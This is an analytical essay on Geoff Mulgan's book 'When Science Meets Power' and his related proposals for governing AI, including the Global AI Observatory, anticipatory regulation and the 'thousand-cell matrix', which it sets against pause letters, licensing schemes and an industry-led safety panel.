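# Geoff Mulgan's "When Science Meets Power" and the governance of AI

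## The book's argument: why politics must guide science and struggles to

*When Science Meets Power* is a book by Geoff Mulgan, a professor at University College London, about the relationship between scientists and governments. Polity Press published it on 24 November 2023. Mulgan argues that decisions about powerful science and technology belong to politics, but that politics in its present form is badly suited to making them. His cases include artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons, genetic modification and synthetic biology.

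Mulgan's background is more in government than in research, though he has a doctorate in telecommunications. From 1997 to 2004, by the dates in the OECD's speaker profile, *Geoff Mulgan*, he worked under Tony Blair as director of the Performance and Innovation Unit, director of the Strategy Unit, and head of policy in the prime minister's office. He ran Nesta, the UK's innovation foundation, from 2011 to 2019, and now teaches in UCL's engineering department.

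Mulgan said in a January 2024 conversation, Jericho Chambers' *An Uneasy Interdependence*, that the Covid-19 pandemic made him write the book. The puzzle behind it dates from the Blair government, which wanted policy to rest on research. Mulgan had the job of making that happen on subjects such as climate change, crime and drug addiction. Helen Pearson, a science journalist who also teaches at UCL, retells what followed in *The Science-Politics Power Struggle*, her review for Issues in Science and Technology. Mulgan's team brought in scientists to review the evidence quickly, and the scientists were so struck by how much they did not know that they could not recommend any course of action. The policymakers went ahead anyway, with little worry about how little they knew. Both groups were acting reasonably by their own standards, because researchers should not claim more than the data support,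 and ministers who wait for complete data often lose the chance to decide.

The book has six parts. The first two cover how science and power connect and how states have used science for conquest, glory and economic growth. The other four cover the clash between scientific and political reasoning, the institutions that might join the two, the mismatch between borderless science and national governments, and finally synthesis, wisdom and judgement.

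### The science-politics paradox

Mulgan opens the introduction with BSL4 laboratories, which work at the highest of four biosafety levels on organisms that can cause life-threatening disease. He cites an estimate of 69 in operation or under construction, most of them in cities, where most neighbours do not know they exist. Some of their researchers combine viruses or make them more transmissible. He writes that no global agreement covers how to run these laboratories, and no official register lists where they are or how safe they are. He still thinks much of the work is necessary. In a podcast interview two months after the book's publication, Carnegie Council's *Quand la science rencontre le pouvoir, avec Geoff Mulgan* (2024), he called it improbable that the pandemic began with a leak from the laboratory in Wuhan, and his example does not depend on that theory.

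Mulgan uses cases like this to build what he calls the science-politics paradox. It starts from the observation that science does a great deal of good but can also do great harm. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million to $100 in two decades, and solar electricity became almost 90 per cent cheaper in the 2010s. In the same years, many people's incomes stagnated in countries such as the US, mental health declined and ecological indicators got worse. Mulgan takes this as a sign that people have not directed a very powerful method especially well, though he does not blame science for all of these problems.

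Someone has to steer science. Governments do it by passing laws, permitting some things and banning others, and choosing which research to fund. Mulgan told Carnegie Council that these are political acts and that a society has no other collective way to steer science. Companies also steer research, and their share is growing. Amazon spent $40 billion on research and development in 2020, compared with about $14 billion of public money in the UK. Mulgan gives these figures to show that public influence has shrunk. The shift also leaves governments to rely mostly on law, because a ministry cannot redirect a company's research by moving a grant.

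Politicians are poorly equipped to use any of these tools. The main forms of modern politics (representatives in a capital city, periodic elections, manifestos) took shape in the nineteenth century, and most politicians learn on the job. Mulgan admits to playing a "slightly mean trick" on senior political figures by asking whether they could talk for five minutes about how the Internet works. Almost none can. This is only an anecdote, since he doesn't say how many people he asked, and a minister may regulate a network sensibly without being able to describe undersea cables. A case from his time in office is more telling. He told Jericho Chambers that he had represented the prime minister's office in discussions of Horizon, the Post Office computer system whose faults later led to the wrongful prosecution of sub-postmasters. He had thought the technology flawed and said so bluntly. Among the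 reasons nobody dropped or fixed it, he listed the wish not to alienate Japanese investors and the lack of anyone with a technical background among the senior people making the decisions.

Mulgan argues in the book that governing science for the public's benefit is the job of politics alone, but that politics "has to change to be able to do this". In the Carnegie interview he was harsher, calling politics in its current forms "woefully ill-suited" to the task. The two claims are compatible because politics can be reformed. Mulgan uses the philosopher Hegel's story of the master and the servant to explain why the problem gets harder with time. Politicians nurtured science as a servant, and the servant now knows far more than the master and has acquired some of the master's power. People used to say that constitutional monarchs reigned but did not govern. Mulgan says the reverse of science,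 that it governs without reigning and is only loosely accountable for its power.

### What "following the science" could settle

Mulgan treats science and politics as two imperfect forms of collective intelligence, or ways for large numbers of people to think together. According to the publisher's summary, science is about what we know and what is, while politics is about what we feel and what matters. Mulgan uses the pandemic to illustrate the difference. Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, repeatedly said that his government was following the science. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, later told the official Covid inquiry that the phrase had become "a millstone around our necks".

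Whitty said little about why, but Mulgan (2023) gave an explanation in an article for Research Professional News that December. Scientists could map the epidemic, design vaccines and warn that infections might grow exponentially. But they had no method for weighing the interests of children against those of the old, mental health against physical health, or safety against the economy, and the government had to do this repeatedly. For example, epidemiologists can estimate how many infections closing schools prevents, and other researchers can estimate the lost learning and the damage to children's mental health. Even if everyone accepts these estimates, somebody still has to decide how much schooling to give up for each death avoided, and another study will not settle that question.

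Mulgan sometimes draws the line between the two logics in the wrong place. He told Carnegie Council that a government might learn from science that infections could become exponential and that it therefore had to act decisively, by locking down or shutting its borders. But a forecast of many deaths justifies an order to stay at home only if the deaths matter more than the lost liberty, which is a value judgement. Nearly everyone made that judgement in March 2020, which is why the step looked scientific. If anything, the slip helps his case, because it shows how easily people mistake a value everybody shares for a scientific finding.

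He also criticises the choice of people involved in the pandemic response. The British advisers knew a lot about biomedical science but much less about mental health. The care sector, he told Jericho Chambers, was "completely voiceless", and the Treasury refused to have an economic equivalent of SAGE, the expert committee that advised on the emergency. Some scientists had in effect become executives, without training for the role or clear accountability.

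*Role of scientific advice in covid-19 policy*, an independent analysis by Jarman, Rozenblum and colleagues, also finds that governments claimed to be following scientific advice in order to legitimise their decisions, but it draws a nearly opposite lesson. It recommends keeping advice separate from decisions, with autonomous advisers and a public record of who advised what and what the government did with it. Mulgan expects this separation to become less and less believable, and wants some scientists to become ministers who answer for what they decide. Separation protects advice from ministers who want a convenient answer, while Mulgan's arrangement stops ministers and advisers from shifting responsibility onto each other. A country could have both autonomous advisory committees and a scientist at the head of a ministry, so long as nobody did both jobs at once.

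### Why scientists should not govern science alone

Politicians' poor preparation is one reason to favour the self-government of science, the view that scientists should direct, judge and regulate their own work. The founders of the Royal Society in London built it on that principle in the seventeenth century. Mulgan grants that scientists had very good reasons for wanting autonomy, which let them speculate and explore difficult subjects, and he still accepts much of the case for it in fundamental research. He thinks the case weakens as the work comes closer to daily life.

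In his best-known line on this, Mulgan writes that scientists are mostly thoughtful and decent people, but he doubts that a society can leave the governing of science to them, just as it cannot let the military run its wars. Generals know more than ministers about how to fight, but their expertise gives them no special standing to decide whether to fight, for what purpose, and how much harm to accept and to whom. Their training may also narrow their view. The comparison fits the BSL4 laboratories well, because the researchers there judge risks that fall largely on neighbours who have never heard of the labs.

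Discussing this part of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, Pearson adds the case of He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genomes of babies. Researchers had already talked a great deal about regulating gene editing, but they had no way to enforce their norms. Scientists can disapprove of a colleague and refuse to publish or fund his work, but they cannot make anything illegal. The case is weaker evidence that governments do better, since no government stopped He in time either. Mulgan makes a related complaint that scientists' public calls to restrain dangerous technologies have little effect because they are vague and offer no plan.

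Mulgan instead asks scientists to share responsibility by answering to the public and helping to make governance work, without taking political decisions in their capacity as scientists. A scientist who becomes a minister takes such decisions as a politician, whom parliament can question and voters can remove. Scientists would have to stop claiming that what others do with their discoveries is no concern of theirs. They would also have to give the public a say in what gets funded, which Mulgan told Jericho Chambers no country had really tried. In a line Pearson quotes, Mulgan says people will fully trust scientists only if they see them caring about the public's interests.

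Mulgan's favourite example of the arrangement working, which he says he discusses in the book, is Britain's regulation of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and embryo research. These alarmed many people more than thirty years ago, and after a huge public debate, Parliament discussed them at greater length than it has any scientific question since. It then created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, a powerful regulator that decides what clinics and researchers may do and must explain its reasoning to the public. By his account in the Carnegie Council interview, experiments continued and the public remained confident. One success in a small, specialised field of medicine is not much to generalise from, but it shows that politicians no better trained than today's could create a regulator that lasted.

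### Research done and research wanted

Besides the risk of harm, Mulgan gives another reason for involving the public, which is that scientists and their funders, left to themselves, do not study what people most want studied. Pearson illustrates this part of the book with an exercise in which patients and health professionals listed the questions they wanted research on osteoarthritis of the knee to answer. Patients wanted research on physiotherapy and coping strategies, but 80 per cent of the clinical trials on the condition were on drugs.

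Mulgan writes of a "striking lack of alignment" between the priorities of science and the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 targets on matters such as hunger, health and clean water that the members of the United Nations (UN) adopted in 2015. This claim draws on STRINGS, a large international study led by the University of Sussex, to which Mulgan contributed a chapter. UNDP's *Science, technology and innovation is not addressing world's most urgent problems* (2022) reports the study's main finding that 60 to 80 per cent of published research and 95 to 98 per cent of innovation activity have no relation to the goals.

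Mulgan told Carnegie Council that the project behind these figures had looked at global spending. Tommaso Ciarli, who led it, described it differently in an interview with UNU-MERIT, a UN research institute in Maastricht. He said his team mapped millions of scientific publications and millions of patents onto the goals, then added a survey of experts and three local case studies. The percentages therefore count papers and patents and don't directly measure spending. Ciarli called the measurement "extremely difficult". He also said the high figures applied to richer countries. In low-income countries the proportions are reversed, with 60 to 80 per cent of research and about 90 per cent of patents related to the goals, but those countries produce only 0.2 per cent of the world's published research.

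A paper unrelated to the goals need not be a waste, either. Much of mathematics and astronomy would fall into that group. It is more damaging that about 60 per cent of the research that does count as relevant concerns a single goal, health and well-being, and mainly addresses the diseases of rich countries. That pattern is hard to explain by curiosity alone, and it supports Mulgan's claim better than the headline finding does.

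### Synthesis, metacognition and training

Mulgan's remedies begin with the problem he met in Blair's government, where policymakers lacked synthesis, which means bringing many studies and other kinds of knowledge together into one assessment that decision-makers can use. The most visible body doing this is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, which assesses climate research for governments and leaves the decisions to them. Thousands of volunteer scientists work in three groups, covering the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and ways of limiting warming. They produce the main reports roughly every six years (Pearce and Mahony, 2023, *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*). Pearson notes that some researchers now want quicker and more systematic methods.

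Mulgan uses "synthesis" to mean more than a review of the scientific literature. In her review of *When Science Meets Power*, the ecologist Rebecca Nesbit says a key message of the book is that governments need more than additional scientific advisers, who tend to know one subject deeply. They also need people who can see both the scientific and the political side of a problem, and who can move between a whole system and the practical difficulty of changing it. Mulgan told Jericho Chambers that Britain had entered the pandemic with "a perfectly smart chief scientist but no machinery of synthesis". He drew on 2022 research into how governments, including those of Singapore, Taiwan, Finland and Germany, organised their knowledge during the pandemic, and said that those with such machinery did significantly better. That may be so, but those countries also differ from Britain in many other ways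 that affect an epidemic.

Before anyone can synthesise knowledge, someone has to decide what to collect. Mulgan borrows the term metacognition, or thinking about how to think, for this step. Pearson's review gives the example of a schoolchild who notices that she learns spellings better with a mnemonic than by rote. A government does the same when it deliberately chooses which kinds of knowledge a problem needs and knows which institutions can supply them. *Generative Shared Intelligence* (Mulgan, 2024), a later paper, gives an example from the pandemic. A government needed real-time data, and not only health data, to see how the virus was spreading. It needed models to judge whether its hospitals would overflow, and research evidence to judge whether compulsory masks would work. Citizens and frontline staff were the best sources on problems that nobody had foreseen. A cabinet that consulted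 only its modellers could have had excellent forecasts and still missed what was happening in care homes.

All this demands more of politicians, so Mulgan wants a "new curriculum for power" that adds data, systems, complexity and psychology to the usual grounding in law and economics. In interviews over the following months, he went further and said that every country needs at least an academy for politicians. Australia has the McKinnon Institute, and in the United States Bloomberg runs a programme for mayors. His strongest example is China, where ministers and governors attend residential courses every year. The example is awkward, though, because Mulgan also told Jericho Chambers that autocracies have trouble with science, since they often suppress uncomfortable information. A trained leader whose subordinates are afraid to bring bad news may make worse decisions than an untrained one with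 a free press, so training looks useful for democracies as an addition to the open institutions they already have, but not as a replacement for them.

### A global observatory for science and technology

None of these national reforms addresses the global mismatch between research and need. Pearson reports Mulgan's suggestion that if governments were inventing the UN today, they would give it bodies to "mobilize knowledge of all kinds" as well as financial institutions such as the World Bank. Mulgan proposes a global observatory for science and technology to track where the world's research budgets go and compare them with the burden of disease and the development goals.

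He had described an earlier version, the "global platform observatory", in his chapter for the STRINGS report, and Research Professional News' *UN Sustainable Development Goals need an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change equivalent* gives the details. The IPCC was the model. Staff would compile comparable data, make forecasts, and set out options for research spending in particular fields and regions. The observatory might advise the UN Secretary-General or sit inside the UN Development Programme. Countries would pay in proportion to their research spending, perhaps starting with the G20 group of large economies, and Mulgan thought it would not be expensive.

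Mulgan also wanted the observatory to try to overcome the secrecy around military and intelligence research. The design looks weakest here, because an adviser to the Secretary-General cannot compel a defence ministry to disclose its research. The observatory could do more on civilian research, by publishing a mismatch that only occasional academic projects now measure. Parliaments and funders would then have to explain the mismatch, though they would still decide whether to move the money. In 2023 Mulgan and five co-authors proposed a similar body for one technology, the Global AI Observatory.

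## How Mulgan applied the argument to AI in 2023

Mulgan wanted a public institution for AI long before he proposed the Observatory. In a February 2016 talk at the Alan Turing Institute in London, which Nesta published as *A machine intelligence commission for the UK*, he proposed a commission able to "interrogate, inspect and influence" the development of the technology. He thought people would not trust new algorithms without such a body, and that the benefits depended on their trust. Human fertilisation was an example of how to earn that trust, while distrust had held back genetically modified crops and the use of personal health data.

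Mulgan presented his idea for a commission in Cambridge in June 2017. *Dr S T Lee Public Policy Lecture 2017* (2017), from the university's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), reports that the commission would study where the technology was heading, reduce its risks and involve the public. Without it, he said, crises and scandals would probably become a major barrier to progress. In July 2018 Nesta, which he still ran, announced that the government was putting the proposal into practice as its new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Five years later Mulgan complained that Britain still expected its existing regulators to cope with AI.

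The book treats AI as one case among several. Mulgan made most of his proposals for AI in articles and interviews from the months around the book's publication.

### Two open letters

Mulgan used AI as an example of both halves of the science-politics paradox. In *Not so Intelligent About Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2023 article in Global Brief, he called politicians "culpably negligent" and said that scientists had misjudged their ability to fill the gap. He wrote that scientists were as badly prepared to design governance as legislators would be to program algorithms. He contrasted this with the treaties on nuclear weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals, where both scientists and politicians had understood the danger and their own role in addressing it.

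Mulgan cited two open letters, from 2015 and 2023, as evidence against the scientists. He wrote that the signatories of both had asked for safety without saying how to achieve it, and that nothing happened either time.

The first letter followed a conference in Puerto Rico convened by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) dates the letter to 11 January 2015. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Stuart Russell, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk signed it. The text, given in the institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommends more research on making AI systems do what people want, and came with a long list of research questions.

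Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark drafted that list, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015). Some of the questions are technical, such as how to prove that a system meets its specification and how to keep control of it once it is running. Others concern liability for driverless cars and whether a ban on autonomous weapons is enforceable. The paper also suggests criteria for judging policies, including whether anyone can verify compliance. It mentions another researcher's idea for a Federal Robotics Commission but does not design an institution.

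Within days, Musk announced $10 million for research grants to carry out the letter's recommendations, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. So Mulgan was wrong that nothing happened, because the signatories had asked for research and got some, though he was right that they had no plan for governing AI.

The 2023 letter is a better target for Mulgan's argument. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. The letter also listed governance measures for developers and policymakers to work on, including new regulators,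 tracking of large computing facilities, outside audits and liability for harm. It did not explain how anyone would verify the pause, or under what law a government could impose it.

Three weeks later the organisers filled part of the gap with the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), which advised governments to make access to large amounts of computing power conditional on a risk assessment. Cloud providers would have to check their customers' identities, and developers of general-purpose systems would be strictly liable for harm. National agencies would have power to audit and enforce, following a blueprint by the economist Anton Korinek. Mulgan did not mention these proposals in his article seven months later. But they were measures for governments to adopt whether or not the laboratories paused, and they would have taken far longer than six months to pass.

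Other researchers had worked on the problem of verification. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described a way for governments to check that nobody was secretly running a very large training run:

1. Software built into specialised AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the neural network in the chip's memory.
2. The developer would keep enough records of the training run to prove to inspectors how it had produced that network.
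3. Governments would track the supply of chips, so that nobody could build up a hidden stock.

Several parts of this scheme still depended on unsolved technical problems, so it could not have policed a pause that spring.

More designs followed before Mulgan's article appeared. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed safety standards, compulsory reporting and enforcement, with licences as an option for the most dangerous models. The 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett described a scheme in which a developer whose model failed tests for dangerous capabilities would pause work on it and notify other developers, who would pause work on similar models until they had adequate precautions. Their versions of the scheme ranged from a voluntary promise to a legal duty, and they warned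 that an agreement among competitors to stop work might break antitrust law. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) called for an international consortium and a global cap on the computing power used to train any one system.

The charge that AI researchers offered no designs was therefore out of date by November 2023. In an essay for the magazine Noema, Mulgan and Divya Siddarth similarly wrote that leading technologists "have little to say that is practical". Siddarth herself co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, though authorship did not imply agreement with the whole paper.

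Mulgan has a stronger case against scientists' habit of setting their own rules. In *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation*, Stilgoe criticises the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering because the researchers its principles would govern had set the agenda. He writes that a 2017 meeting on AI repeated some of the mistakes and produced "weak and speculative principles".

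Better designs would probably not have produced a pause. When the six months were up, Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, said that companies were "unable or unwilling" to say when or how they might slow down (Future of Life Institute's *Six Month Pause Expiry Press Release with Signatories* (2023)). No government compelled them. Scientists cannot compel companies either, however well they draft their proposals, and this is a stronger argument for Mulgan's paradox than the one he made from the letters.

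### The fertility regulator as a model

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority is the only model for AI regulation that Mulgan definitely discusses in the book. He asked in the Carnegie Council interview why AI had no equivalent. A similar AI regulator would decide, for example, whether police forces could use a face-recognition system, and would publish its reasons so that people could dispute them. Mulgan contrasted the British approach with more rigid responses elsewhere, such as bans on stem cell research.

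The Authority could also draw on earlier work on the moral questions. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry into fertilisation and embryo research. One result was the rule that scientists may not grow a human embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days, which was in place decades before they could keep one alive that long. In Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), a peer who recommended the inquiry as a model for AI pointed out that embryos survived only a couple of days outside the body at the time of the inquiry.

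AI has no equally clear line. Regulators could use the amount of computing power used to train a model, but Anderljung and colleagues see this only as a first way to identify models that might be dangerous, because better data and algorithms can produce the same abilities with less computing power. An AI model is also much easier to copy than a fertility clinic. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted it on several websites, against the terms of release. A British regulator can withdraw a clinic's licence and expect the treatment to stop, but it has no similar power over a model on thousands of private computers abroad.

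The fertility law itself has aged. In a June 2026 debate, another peer praised it as a global achievement but said that Britain risked falling behind because it had been first (Parallel Parliament, 2026). If a law on embryos needs updating after 36 years, a law on AI will need updating much sooner. Mulgan's next proposal addresses this problem.

### Anticipatory regulation, step by step

In the same interview, Mulgan described anticipatory regulation, which he said he had advocated for quite a while. He did not say whether it was in the book. Under the model that prevailed from the 1990s, regulators gave companies certainty through a few simple principles and perhaps revised them every 20 years. He thinks this fails when nobody knows what will be on sale in two years. Under anticipatory regulation, legislators would tell a regulator what outcomes to achieve and leave it to set the rules.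 The regulator would grant temporary licences with conditions, collect data on what happened, and review each licence after about a year.

A hypothetical company has a program that reads chest X-rays and picks out those that need no further attention. The law requires that such tools miss no more cancers than doctors do. The regulator first tests the program on old X-rays with known diagnoses. It then licenses five hospitals to use the program for a year, on condition that a radiologist still checks every X-ray and the hospitals report every cancer the program misses. At the review, the program has matched the radiologists in four hospitals but missed twice as many cancers in the fifth, which has older scanners. The regulator renews the licence for the newer scanners, where radiologists now need to check only a random sample of X-rays, and bars the program from the older scanners until the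 company fixes it.

A fixed rule written before the trial would probably have allowed the program everywhere or nowhere. Britain may soon hold similar trials. A minister said that the medicines regulator was moving to allow a "sandbox", or supervised trial, for AI medical devices (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026)).

The method works here because missed cancers are common enough to count and the hospitals can switch the program off. It is much less useful against rare disasters. If a model had a one per cent chance each year of helping someone cause a catastrophe, 99 out of 100 annual reviews would find nothing wrong. A regulator also cannot recall a model that anyone can download. For the most capable models, Anderljung and colleagues also want monitoring after release and new risk assessments when new information appears, but they want tests for dangerous capabilities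 and outside scrutiny to come before release.

### The car and the thousand-cell matrix

Mulgan argued against relying on one general rule for AI by comparing AI with cars, in both the Global Brief article and the Carnegie Council interview. Cars became acceptable through many measures rather than a single safety law. Over more than a century, governments added speed limits, road markings, driving tests, seat belts, drink-driving laws, emissions standards and speed bumps, and drivers picked up informal norms. Mulgan expects AI to need an even more complicated mixture.

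He calls this mixture the "thousand-cell matrix". Mulgan and Siddarth give a smaller version in the Noema essay, a table with columns for harms, areas of life and possible responses. Each of the three columns has eight entries, which makes 512 combinations; ten entries in each would make a thousand. The response might be openness about how a system reaches its results for bias in policing, legal liability for bias in lending, and outright bans for disasters in war. Another of the eight responses is licensing of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run.

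In Global Brief, Mulgan used the matrix to criticise scientists who, he said, talked as if generic licensing or rules on safety would be enough. He named none of them. Anderljung and colleagues, the most prominent researchers to discuss licences that year, thought they were justified only for the highest-risk activities. They also called regulation of the most advanced models "only one part of a broader policy portfolio", a view close to Mulgan's own.

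The car comparison supports general rules more than Mulgan acknowledges. Seat belt and emissions standards apply to the vehicle itself, wherever people drive it, and manufacturers must meet them before selling the car. Foundation models need similar rules because one model may underlie products in medicine, banking and education, and a fault in it can affect all of them at once. Regulators who each oversee only their own sector might never see the common cause.

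Licensing at this level would be difficult, though. *Certified Safe*, a detailed later scheme for approving advanced models, acknowledges that a regulator may struggle to specify complete and attainable conditions for release, and that companies may struggle to prove they have met them (*Certified Safe* (2024)). The matrix is a useful warning that licences would leave most everyday harms untouched. But it gives no order of priority, so a minister with time for only three new laws could not use it to choose them.

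### The Global AI Observatory

Mulgan thought governments needed to know what was happening in AI before they adopted any rules for it. The book lists existing international bodies that gather knowledge on global problems, but the full plan for one on AI appeared separately, on 6 July 2023. Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023) set it out in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, and called the observatory a necessary condition for more serious regulation later. Thomas Malone is a professor at MIT, and the other four authors, including Siddarth, came from research groups working on collective intelligence and the governance of AI.

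They gave the Observatory six functions:

1. It would keep a global database of incidents in a standard format, recording what each system was for and how its makers had trained and tested it. Mulgan later compared this with the way airlines share reports of accidents and near misses.
2. It would register the AI systems with the largest effects, judged by how many people they affect, how many hours people spend with them and how much is at stake. Ideally it would also set rules for giving outsiders access to models.
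3. It would bring together basic facts about spending, locations, research fields and uses, much of which companies keep obscure.
4. Working groups would study the effects on areas such as jobs, education, media and healthcare, counting benefits as well as harms.
5. It would offer governments options for regulation, and possibly model laws to adapt.
6. It would publish an annual report on the state of AI, with predictions focused on technologies likely to arrive in the following two to three years.

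The fifth function matters most to small countries. Mulgan told Carnegie Council that only a handful of the world's 200 or so governments had any deep capacity in AI. The fifth function also conflicts slightly with the authors' promise to concentrate on facts and leave prescription to governments, since drafting a model law involves some political choices. *The world needs a global AI observatory*, by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, gives a shorter version of the plan with only four functions, omitting the model laws and the general data on spending.

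The Observatory's members would include governments, scientific bodies and universities, and they would nominate the experts, as IPCC members do. The selection process would aim for a wide range of disciplines and countries, and for openness about conflicts of interest. The authors wanted formal links with UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and other bodies. They recognised that the Observatory would have to win over the US, China, the UK, the EU and India, as well as the large companies.

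They modelled the Observatory on the IPCC, but wanted it to assess new developments much faster and revise its findings as it went. It would take contributions from thousands of scientists and citizens. It might also reward employees who reported harmful or illegal conduct, as the US government does. Such rewards would help with a difficulty particular to AI, which is that companies keep much of the most important work secret. The authors did not say what a company would have to disclose, or who could force it to.

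The same month, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) described a similar body, a Commission on Frontier AI, also with the IPCC as a possible model, and noted several recent proposals of this kind.

### A narrower panel from the industry

In October 2023, people from inside the industry published *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), which also took the IPCC as its starting point. Mustafa Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind and signed the 2015 letter. His six co-authors included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

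| | Global AI Observatory | International Panel on AI Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Social and economic effects as well as safety | Safety and security only |
| Participants | Governments, scientific bodies and universities as members, with contributions from citizens | Experts from companies, universities, governments and civil society |
| Information | Incident reports, a register of systems, possible access to models, whistleblowers | Scientific evidence, and details that companies feel comfortable sharing |
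| Role in policy | Options for regulation and model laws | None of its own; findings to inform governments |

The narrower panel would have been easier to set up. Experts can assess whether a model helps people make weapons without agreeing on how AI should affect schools or wages, and a promise to protect intellectual property might have persuaded companies to share more. But the panel would have left out most of Mulgan's matrix, including the biased welfare and credit decisions that were already affecting people in 2023. It would also have relied on the goodwill of the companies it was assessing.

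In Global Brief, Mulgan still welcomed the fact that some in the industry had "come around to this idea", though in the same article he accused governments of letting companies set the agenda. The two remarks are consistent if companies help supply the facts and governments decide what to study. Under Suleyman's plan, however, a group that included the heads of AI companies had already chosen the subject.

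## What reviewers said, and the objections the proposals face

### The reviews

Reviewers liked the book. Pearson, who reviewed it for Issues in Science and Technology in spring 2024, accepts Mulgan's diagnosis that science needs governing and that politics struggles to do it. She particularly liked his discussion of the gap between the research scientists do and the research people want, and she agrees that scientists should debate their priorities more openly with the public. But she sometimes wished Mulgan had written a "pithy policy brief" with bullet points, because a shorter summary would help people discuss his ideas and how to apply them.

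The book is 261 pages, which is not unusually long, so she probably found it more dense than long. Mulgan had already written something close to the brief she wanted on AI, since the plan for the Global AI Observatory fits into six bullet points.

Pearson discloses in her review that she, like Mulgan, has a post at UCL. She is also a senior editor at Nature, and RoRI's *Science advice in a populist age* (2025) lists her among the speakers at a seminar that Mulgan's department co-hosted in December 2025. These connections make her a less detached reviewer, though they don't make her judgement wrong.

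Nesbit's review in The Biologist is short and contains no criticism. She calls the book readable and thought-provoking, and describes its messages as a humbling reminder of scientists' limitations. Nature also reviewed the book, but the publisher's page quotes only one line, with some words cut from the middle and no reviewer named. The line calls the book engaging and "packed with wisdom". Publishers choose such lines to sell books, so we can't tell from this one what Nature's reviewer disliked.

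The same page carries four endorsements, which are not reviews either. One is from Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote the industry's plan for a panel on AI safety. Another is from Peter Gluckman, president of the International Science Council, which was to have formal links with the Observatory.

Pearson mentions AI in one sentence, saying that the field's leaders have called for regulation but offered few concrete proposals, and that some technology groups protested against the EU's AI Act. Nesbit doesn't mention AI. Neither discusses the Observatory or anticipatory regulation. Researchers writing about international assessments of AI or about public trust in science raise more searching objections. Their work isn't about Mulgan's book, but it bears directly on his proposals.

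### Interweaving science and politics while keeping facts apart

Pearson quotes Mulgan's view that science no longer simply feeds information into politics and that "we need to interweave and synthesize the two". The Observatory seems to rest on the opposite principle, since Mulgan and colleagues wanted it to earn legitimacy by concentrating on "facts and analysis more than prescription" and leaving prescription to governments.

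Horizons' *Science, democracy, and the terms of engagement* (2026) gives a reason for keeping science and politics apart that goes beyond Mulgan's remarks on the pandemic. Political choices create winners and losers, and treating such choices as scientific questions can seriously damage trust in science, presumably because the losers then blame the scientists.

Mulgan doesn't explain how keeping science and politics apart fits with interweaving them, but where he wants them to mix suggests an answer. In December 2023 he wrote that governments trying to control the risks of AI would need "structures and people able to handle science and politics simultaneously". On this reading, the Observatory would supply facts, and a team inside each government would combine them with the budget, the law and what voters want. *Virtual diversity revisited*, a paper on what makes science distinctive, compares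 science and politics to water and oil in an emulsion, which are hard to separate but remain different substances. A minister's team could mix science and politics safely if it could still tell parliament which part of a decision was a forecast and which was a preference.

This answer works better for the minister's team than for the Observatory, which would also have to make value judgements. To compile its register of important AI systems, it would have to decide whether a program that wrongly refuses benefits to 10,000 people matters more than one that wastes an hour a day for ten million. The Observatory would also measure political polarisation, and a government that dislikes opposition would define polarisation differently from one that welcomes it.

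Existing bodies deal with this by giving governments a formal role. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) describes how member states of IPBES, the UN-linked platform on biodiversity, settle the scope and outline of an assessment at the start. The IPCC goes further, since representatives of 195 governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line. So Mulgan's own model already mixes science and politics to some extent. If governments set the Observatory's questions and scientists wrote the answers, both of his principles could hold.

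The plan's model laws are harder to fit into that division of labour. Mulgan favours prescription, and in *Analysis is not enough. Social sciences should propose solutions* (2026) he complains that British universities have offered very little to a government that wants ideas, including on how to regain sovereignty over AI. But while a minister can ignore a professor's plan or choose among twenty rival ones, a model law from an intergovernmental body would appear to have the backing of the world's scientists. The Observatory would be safer publishing several options with their likely effects and leaving the drafting to somebody else.

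### Speed, inclusion, rigour and company secrets

Pouget and colleagues wrote their paper after a workshop in July 2024, while governments were negotiating a UN scientific panel on AI. It was published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which is separate from the Carnegie Council, the publisher of the Observatory plan. They describe an ideal assessment that would appear at least once a year, cover every important issue, use current data, meet high scientific standards and be accepted by policymakers everywhere. They think it nearly impossible for one organisation to do all this in a single process, which is roughly what the Observatory was supposed to do.

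Inclusion slows an assessment. Governments that help draft a report are more likely to accept it, but they also negotiate over its wording, and the IPCC's process typically takes five to seven years. The sixth IPCC assessment ran from 2015 to 2023 and involved more than 700 selected authors and thousands of expert reviewers (Geden 2025). The Observatory's predictions cover technologies only two or three years away, which on that timetable would be in use before the predictions came out.

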